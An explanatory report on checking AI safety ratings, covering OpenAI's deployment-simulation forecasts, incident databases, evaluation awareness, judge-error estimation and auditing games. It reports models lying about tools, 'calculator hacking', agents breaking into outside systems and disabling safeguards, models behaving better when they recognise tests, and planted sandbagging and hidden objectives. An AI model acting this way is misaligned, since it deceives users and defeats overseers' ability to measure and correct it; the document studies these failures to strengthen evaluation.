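An auditor can look for a shared error by scoring the same answers with a different judge. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test in Wang and colleagues' study both used judges from OpenAI. When the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the adjusted correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so the use of OpenAI judges for both tests probably explains little of the correlation. This check would miss an error that OpenAI's and Google's models share.

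## Comparing predicted misbehaviour with behaviour after release

The most direct check on a safety score is to compare it with the model's behaviour after release. OpenAI has come closest to doing this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often they did. Their method, deployment simulation, uses an unreleased model to regenerate the replies in real past conversations.

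### How deployment simulation works

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Generate new replies. The unreleased model answers each message.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
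4. Make the forecast. The researchers fix the instructions for a judge model. If it labels 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. Measure again after release. The same judge, with the same instructions, labels the released model's real replies. The researchers check whether they missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether they predicted the direction of each change, and how close the forecast rates were.

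The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts cover GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven categories are for disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, meaning the researchers froze them before looking at the outcomes.

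Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was a naive forecast, which assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### What the forecasts got right

When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the older Challenging Prompts test. The simulation was right in 84% of such cases across all 20 categories, including those the older test does not cover.

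The two methods differed on five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the older test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

But nobody knows before a release which rates will change this much. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

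These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

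The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the rate had tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that.

Models are also unlikely to mistake conversations from real use for tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that safety testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests.

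### Where the forecasts failed

The study's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the naive forecast, and the results do not support it. Williams and colleagues scored both by log-loss, where lower is better. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

The correlation between forecast and actual rates, 0.91 on a log scale across 60 forecasts, is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Some categories are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

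The worst error was in predicting calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The naive forecast of 11.0 was about a third of the actual rate. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved even though it was getting worse.

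To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so the large gap had to come from the simulated environment. It used different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment, but a new forecast would have to confirm this.

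The errors also tended to make GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. The forecast was too low in eight of the 11 categories of disallowed content, too high in two and right in one.

The audit for new problems has had only one real test, a retrospective run that found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and the audit might have missed a rarer problem.

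### How far the study counts as verification

OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations, the judge and the analysis. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because the conversations are private.

Using the same judge before and after release also hides the judge's errors. If the judge misses half of all lies, a forecast of 100 lies per 100,000 replies would match a measured rate of 100, even though the true rate would be 200. The study tests whether OpenAI can predict its judge's labels, not whether those labels are right. The researchers reused judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards.

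The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but OpenAI did not make them entirely before release. It registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts and corrected them. The p-values, for the hypothesis that the simulation is better, changed each time:

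| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival. The dates are also slightly inconsistent. Williams and colleagues say they registered the first set on 6 March, before the release, but their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after the release, which would put the release on 5 March. A difference in time zones could explain this, and either way they registered the forecasts before the window opened.

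Both corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That error had made the naive forecast seem much less accurate than it was. A company that only wanted to promote its method could have left the error undisclosed, so the disclosure makes the paper more credible.

OpenAI was less candid in its public announcement. It reported that the simulation beat the naive forecast in categories with large changes, but left out that the simulation failed to do so overall. It also put the largest errors at "roughly 10x", although the error for calculator hacking was about twice that.

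The researchers left out OpenAI's business accounts, developers' use of the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with file attachments. They measured GPT-5.4 for only two weeks. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they did between successive models, so a different fortnight might have given different results.

### What outsiders can do with public chats

An outside auditor can run the same simulation on WildChat's public conversations, which date from 2023–24. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

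Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

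Outsiders also lack access to a model's private reasoning, which can show whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may mostly pick up ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, and that the judge, GPT-5.4, may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, gave almost the same ranking but could share that bias.

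The main obstacle for outsiders is that they can't check their forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll could calculate their errors only because OpenAI gave them the real rates. Nobody has published such a comparison for another developer's models, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because its users were talking to ChatGPT models.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures:

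p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A clean test of 100,000 conversations therefore leaves a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100,000. The last column of the table shows the chance that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would appear at all:

| Conversations tested | Upper bound if none fail | Chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 in a million | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 10% |
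| 10 million | 0.3 in a million | 63% |
| 30 million | 0.1 in a million | 95% |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times a month in a product with a billion monthly conversations, but a simulation of a million conversations would most likely contain no examples of it. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

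The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. An audit that has to notice a new kind of failure by itself needs more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new problem that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new problems. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new problems more common than about 29 in a million, whereas 3/n would give a bound of about 4 in a million.

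One remedy is to oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about explosives, and a certain kind of failure happens only in those conversations. If a test of a million of them found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate across all conversations would be 3 in a billion. But this bound is wrong if the failure can also happen in conversations about other topics.

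These comparisons do not cover deliberate attacks. A failure that ordinary users encounter once in ten million conversations may be easy for an attacker to produce.

### Incident databases as outcome data

Without a developer's logs, an auditor has to turn to public databases of AI incidents. There is no shortage of entries. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in three databases. The number of entries depends on three things:

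recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

An auditor wants to know the harm per use, but the databases give only the total.

The share of incidents that gets recorded depends mostly on journalists and volunteers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known incident databases, as a record of what people report more than of what happens. A single volunteer often submits most of the reports on an incident, and one said they stopped searching when they ran out of time. Companies add little to the record. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents involving them in their US securities filings.

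New laws may not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities need not publish the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and neither requires those incidents to be disclosed publicly.

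One entry can also cover one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 entries described safety tests, with no user at risk. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of cases they covered rose at least 5,000-fold. An auditor could not tell from either increase whether chatbots had become more dangerous, because the number of such conversations is not public.

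Self-driving cars are unusual in having public usage figures, since California publishes the miles they drive. Even with those figures, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe crashes. Deepfake software has no such figures, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates its use from the number of people who bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

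Assigning an incident to a particular model is even harder. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents by company, with 39 for Tesla, 36 for Facebook and 20 for OpenAI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found no version numbers in the databases it examined. One entry it found was about smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which an auditor should not count as misbehaviour by Grok. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that the databases also lack activity logs and details of the tools involved.

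An incident's date may not be enough for an auditor to infer which version of a model was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings, and had only the date in the database for the other 865. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after about a month, so an entry dated a few weeks late could count against the wrong model.

### The missing study

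No published study appears to compare AI models' safety scores with their later incidents. Yu and colleagues warn that unless a toxicity score is calibrated against real outcomes, halving it may not halve users' exposure to harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks companies disclosed in filings to investors. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. These results show which risks companies disclose, but not whether models with better safety scores cause less harm.

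The best evidence on published scores is probably a by-product of OpenAI's study, because OpenAI publishes Challenging Prompts results in its system cards. In 16 of the 27 comparisons (59%), these scores correctly predicted whether misbehaviour in ordinary chats would rise or fall, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. The study did not measure harm, and all the models came from one developer.

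### Agents that broke the rules in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

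It is hard to tell whether these incidents contradicted the developers' published safety ratings when those ratings are expressed in words. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, calls the prevalence of overreach, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, "very low". OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and gave Astra a tool simulator, a second model that imitates the responses of real software. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions of this kind by Astra, compared with 73 by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

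Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. Whether this is very low depends on how many tasks OpenAI's staff run and how much damage one action can do. It is also unclear which actions the phrase covers, since the monitor found milder problems in 13.6% of tasks. The simulation was also less convincing than the one for chats. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

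A verbal rating of the chance of an incident is even harder to score. Suppose developers rate the risk of a serious unauthorised action as "very low" for 20 models, and one model then commits such an action. Whether this discredits the ratings depends on the probability that the words stood for:

| Meaning of "very low" | Chance of at least one incident among 20 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
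| 0.1% | 2% |

If a developer had predicted misbehaviour at 0.1%, an incident after release would be strong evidence that its ratings were too optimistic, whereas at 5% an incident was to be expected. A developer that never gave a number can claim afterwards that the incident was to be expected.

The developer can also argue that the rating did not apply, since it may cover only the released product with its safeguards. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during a test. The conditions a model runs under can greatly change how often it misbehaves. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

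Tests designed after an incident also cannot show whether testing predicts behaviour after release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which agents are given a task that is too hard and have an opportunity to attack nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The test captures the problem well, but OpenAI designed it with the incident in mind, so Sol's result is not a successful prediction.

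A forum post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". To be scorable, a rating has to state the event, the setting and safeguards it covers, the period, the probability or rate, and who will decide whether the event happened. For example:

"Between 1 October and 31 December, this model has a 1% probability of gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, in testing or in use. An outside evaluator with access to our logs will decide whether it did."

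A track record of 50 such forecasts would be informative. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of four or more of the 50 events happening would be about 0.2%.

Checking even 50 forecasts against outcomes would reveal almost nothing about their accuracy for catastrophes with a probability of one in 10,000 or less. Developers could instead forecast less serious actions that might lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI could have forecast 63 serious actions per 100,000 tasks, based on 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. Chance alone gives a 95% range of about 43 to 88, but a range of 30 to 125 would be more realistic because the GPT-5.4 forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's monitor could then count the actions after release, and anyone with access to the logs could check the count.

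## Checking a rating when the true answer is unknown

For some safety ratings, no later event will show whether the rater was right. A model may conceal a flaw or behave well only when it recognises a test. It may also be able to help cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so a year without incidents is little evidence either way. An auditor can still check how the rater arrived at the rating.

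### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, mentioning it and changing its behaviour in response. Only the change in behaviour affects a safety score, but recognition and mentions are easier to measure.

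The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected records of 413 tests and 333 real chats and coding sessions. They wrote or reused 20 questions, such as whether an interaction served a real need, and chose up to five that worked best for each model. Each record's score was the share of the model's answers that suggested it was a test. Concordance here means how often a test scored higher than a real interaction. Across 12 models, it ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

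The result depends on the question asked and on which model wrote the replies. On the same records from two work-related benchmarks, GPT-5.4 scored at most 0.05 when asked about the motive for the interaction and above 0.89 when asked about the origin of the interaction. Real sessions with Claude Opus scored an average of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for sessions with Gemini, so a different mix of records could change which model seems most aware.

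Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly.

Reading a model's reasoning gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that mentions of testing rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that do not reason in writing mention testing less than 1% of the time.

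Raters usually have a judge model read the reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, and the judge needs checking too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a human reader agreed with the judge on 47 of 50 pieces of reasoning. The judge had found no awareness in only 15 of the 50. Even if it was right about all 15, its error rate on such labels could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

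In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activations of six open-weight models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They compared each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference to score how test-like any prompt appeared to the model. At the best layer of each model, this score separated real chats from an honesty test with a concordance above 0.7, though part of that may reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

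A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would contain one (the rank correlation was at most 0.19). A rater that reads only a model's answers could therefore miss most of its awareness.

### How awareness affects a score

The effect on a safety score depends on how much the model's behaviour changes:

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × f + a × g

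Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, g is its failure rate in those runs, and f is its failure rate in the others. The two invented models below recognise tests equally often, but only Model B behaves differently when it does:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when it does not suspect a test | 6% | 10% |
| Failure rate when it suspects a test | 6% | 2% |
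| Share of test runs in which it suspects a test | 60% | 60% |
| Failure rate in the test | 6% | 5.2% |
| Failure rate in use, if it suspects a test 5% of the time | 6% | 9.6% |

Model B gets the better safety score but fails more often in use. If a rater published only the recognition rate of 60%, buyers could not tell the two models apart.

Dropping the runs in which Model B mentions a test would not fully correct its score. Suppose it mentions the test in half of the runs in which it recognises one. That leaves the 40% of runs in which it doesn't recognise a test and the 30% in which it does but doesn't mention it. The failure rate across these runs is (0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 6.6%, still well below 9.6%.

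There is some evidence that real models behave differently when they recognize a test. A talk on FAR.AI's website, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, Claude mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features themselves, although suppressing them may have had other effects too. A study by the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

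A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always improve its safety score. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds, which is a reasonable default but can be wrong.

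Training a model to stop mentioning tests may not stop it from behaving differently in them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until a detector found no mention of a test. The difference in type hints between tests and real use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained this habit in, the result shows that models can adapt to tests without mentioning them, but not how common this is. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, from the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team, uses the same harmless marker to estimate how much awareness of tests goes unmentioned.

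Raters can reduce the problem with more realistic tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic scenario, and that removing system-prompt instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested. Williams and colleagues simulated ordinary chats that looked no more like tests to GPT-5.2 than real traffic did.

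If a model remains highly aware that it is being tested, a rater may do better to withhold the rating. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

### Estimating a judge's accuracy without reference labels

Even when a model behaves naturally, the rater may not know which of its answers are unsafe. For example, experts may disagree about whether an explanation would help someone build a weapon. Without true labels, the rater cannot directly measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, and so cannot correct the unsafe rate for the judge's errors.

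Medical researchers had the same problem with diseases that no test detects perfectly. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by using both on two populations with different rates of disease. For an AI rater, the tests are two judges and the populations are two pools of answers, such as replies to mild prompts and replies to aggressive ones.

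Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the two judges flag it. The four shares add up to 100%, so each pool gives three independent quantities and the two pools together give six. There are also six unknowns: each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and each pool's unsafe rate.

Suppose the first judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the second 0.80 and 0.90. The unsafe rates are 5% in Pool 1 and 40% in Pool 2. The rater knows none of these figures and sees only this:

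| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 4.1% | 29.1% |
| Only the first judge flags | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Only the second judge flags | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Neither flags | 81.3% | 52.1% |

For example, both judges flag 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 3.6% of the answers in Pool 1 correctly and 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5% wrongly, which makes 4.1%. The rater can work backwards from the table as follows, using unrounded figures:

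1. Add up each judge's flags. The first judge flags 9.25% of Pool 1 and 39% of Pool 2, a difference of 0.2975. The second flags 13.5% and 38%, a difference of 0.245.
2. Calculate how much more often the judges flag the same answer than they would by chance. This excess is 0.04075 − 0.0925 × 0.135 ≈ 0.0283 in Pool 1 and 0.291 − 0.39 × 0.38 = 0.1428 in Pool 2. It arises because unsafe answers tend to get both flags.
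3. Divide each excess by the product of the two differences, 0.2975 × 0.245 ≈ 0.0729. This gives r₁ ≈ 0.388 and r₂ ≈ 1.959. The judges' accuracy cancels out, so these ratios depend only on the unsafe rates.
4. Calculate the gap between the unsafe rates, D = 1 / √(4r₁ + (1 + r₂ − r₁)²) = 0.35.
5. Calculate the unsafe rate in Pool 1, (1 − D × (1 + r₂ − r₁)) / 2 = 0.05. The rate in Pool 2 is then 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40.
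6. Divide each judge's difference from step 1 by D. This gives J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.85 for the first judge and 0.70 for the second.
7. Find the false-alarm rates. For the first judge, this is 0.0925 − 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.05, so its specificity is 0.95 and its sensitivity is 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90. The same calculation for the second judge gives 0.90 and 0.80.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which both judges do worse than random guessing. The rater has to assume that this solution is false.

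The estimate is exact only because the example has no sampling error. With 1,000 answers in each pool, chance could easily raise the number of answers both judges flag in Pool 1 from 41 to 47. If each judge's total stayed the same, the estimated unsafe rate would rise from 5% to 6.3%.

The two pools also need different rates of unsafe answers, and each judge has to be equally accurate on both. A judge's accuracy may differ between the pools because aggressive prompts can produce answers that are harder to judge. Using two models' answers as the pools has the same weakness, since Fiedler found that one judge's accuracy differed greatly between models.

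*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already described a method that works with any number of judges. It starts with a rough label for each answer, such as the majority vote, and uses these labels to estimate how often each judge errs. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is unsafe, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With three judges and two pools, the rater has 14 quantities and only eight unknowns to estimate, which leaves six quantities to check whether the assumptions fit the data.

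### When judges share errors

Both methods assume that the judges' errors are independent among answers with the same true label. For example, if one judge wrongly flags a safe answer, the other must not be more likely to flag it as well. Language models trained on similar data may well violate this assumption, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes did.

Suppose the two judges above are as accurate as before, but both wrongly flag the same 4% of safe answers, perhaps because these answers mention weapons in a harmless context. With independent errors, they would both flag only 0.5%. The same seven steps now give:

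| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, Pool 1 | 5% | 10.3% |
| Unsafe rate, Pool 2 | 40% | 43.3% |
| First judge's specificity | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Second judge's specificity | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The method counts the shared false alarms as unsafe answers, so it doubles the estimated unsafe rate in Pool 1 and estimates that the first judge never raises a false alarm. The rater could not detect the error from the data, because six unknowns can fit six quantities perfectly even when the assumptions are wrong.

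A shared blind spot has the opposite effect. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 7.5% and 60%, and a third of the unsafe answers are so subtle that both judges treat them exactly like safe ones. The judges would produce the same table of flags as in the first example, so the rater would again estimate unsafe rates of 5% and 40%. The rater would also estimate the first judge's sensitivity at 0.90, when it is actually about 0.62.

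A third judge with the same blind spot would not help, since its flags would be just as consistent with the wrong answer. A different kind of judge might help, such as a chemist who tries to work out whether the instructions would succeed. The rater should also have people check a random sample of the answers that every judge passed, because that group would contain any harmful answers the judges all missed.

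### Planted flaws

Better judges still cannot find a flaw that never appears in the test. Researchers have therefore begun to plant flaws in models and see whether evaluators find them, in exercises called auditing games. One team trains the models and knows which flaws they have, and a second team investigates them without that knowledge.

Anthropic's 2025 game used a model trained to conceal an objective related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. People who know the answer cannot play again, so Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so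 they might do worse on a new one. Another agent, built to search broadly for problems, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it collected.

The AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was harder because some of the models had no flaw to find. The flaw planted in the others was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities would get a falsely reassuring rating. The trainers made two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the trainers prove that the models still had the ability. They gave two of the three honest models harmless oddities to confuse the investigators.

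The investigators spent 160 person-hours on conversations, prompting and the models' internal activations. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. The last two columns show how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | True state | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
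| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model. The investigators got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second, while calling every model honest would have got three right. They caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, but wrongly suspected all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Concordance was 0.33 in the first phase, which is worse than chance, and 0.58 in the second, with only six pairs to compare.

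After the first phase, the investigators wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's trainers had taught it to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. In the second phase, Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct example, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would probably have worked. However, a rise in scores doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability, because training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too.

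Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench has 56 models, so its detection rates are more precise. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in four ways. They trained the models either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to teach them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses.

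With ordinary chat alone, the agent named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools distracted the agent and made it less successful. Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained, averaging 51.3% of runs across tools on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

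These rates are generous because the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses. AuditBench also gives no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that false alarms could be common. A different AI auditor examined the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, and correctly concluded that there was none in only 49% of attempts with one prompt and 53% with another.

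A false-alarm rate near 50% would make an audit almost useless. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an auditor reports a flaw in 58% of flawed models and 50% of clean ones. A model reported as flawed would then have a 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.45) ≈ 11% chance of being flawed, barely higher than the 10% before the audit.

### Scoring a rater on planted flaws

None of these exercises tested a vendor's published ratings, but an auditor could use the same design. The auditor would train some copies of an open-weight model to have flaws that the vendor says its rating covers, such as a weakness to a particular kind of jailbreak. The other copies would get a similar amount of training and some harmless quirks, so that the vendor could not identify the flawed copies just by noticing which had been altered. The vendor would then rate all the copies without knowing which were flawed.

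Suppose the vendor gives a low grade to 12 of 20 flawed models and 2 of 20 clean ones. Its detection rate is 60% (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%), and its false-alarm rate is 10% (1% to 32%). These intervals are wide, but the auditor can make more flawed models to test, whereas it can't and shouldn't create more real incidents. The auditor could also test for a danger that has never occurred by planting a harmless stand-in for it.

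The vendor should not know when it is being tested, or it might examine the test models more carefully than its usual ones. This is hard to arrange if the vendor chooses which models to rate. The auditor would also need to use new flaws in each test, because the vendor could learn to look for the old ones.

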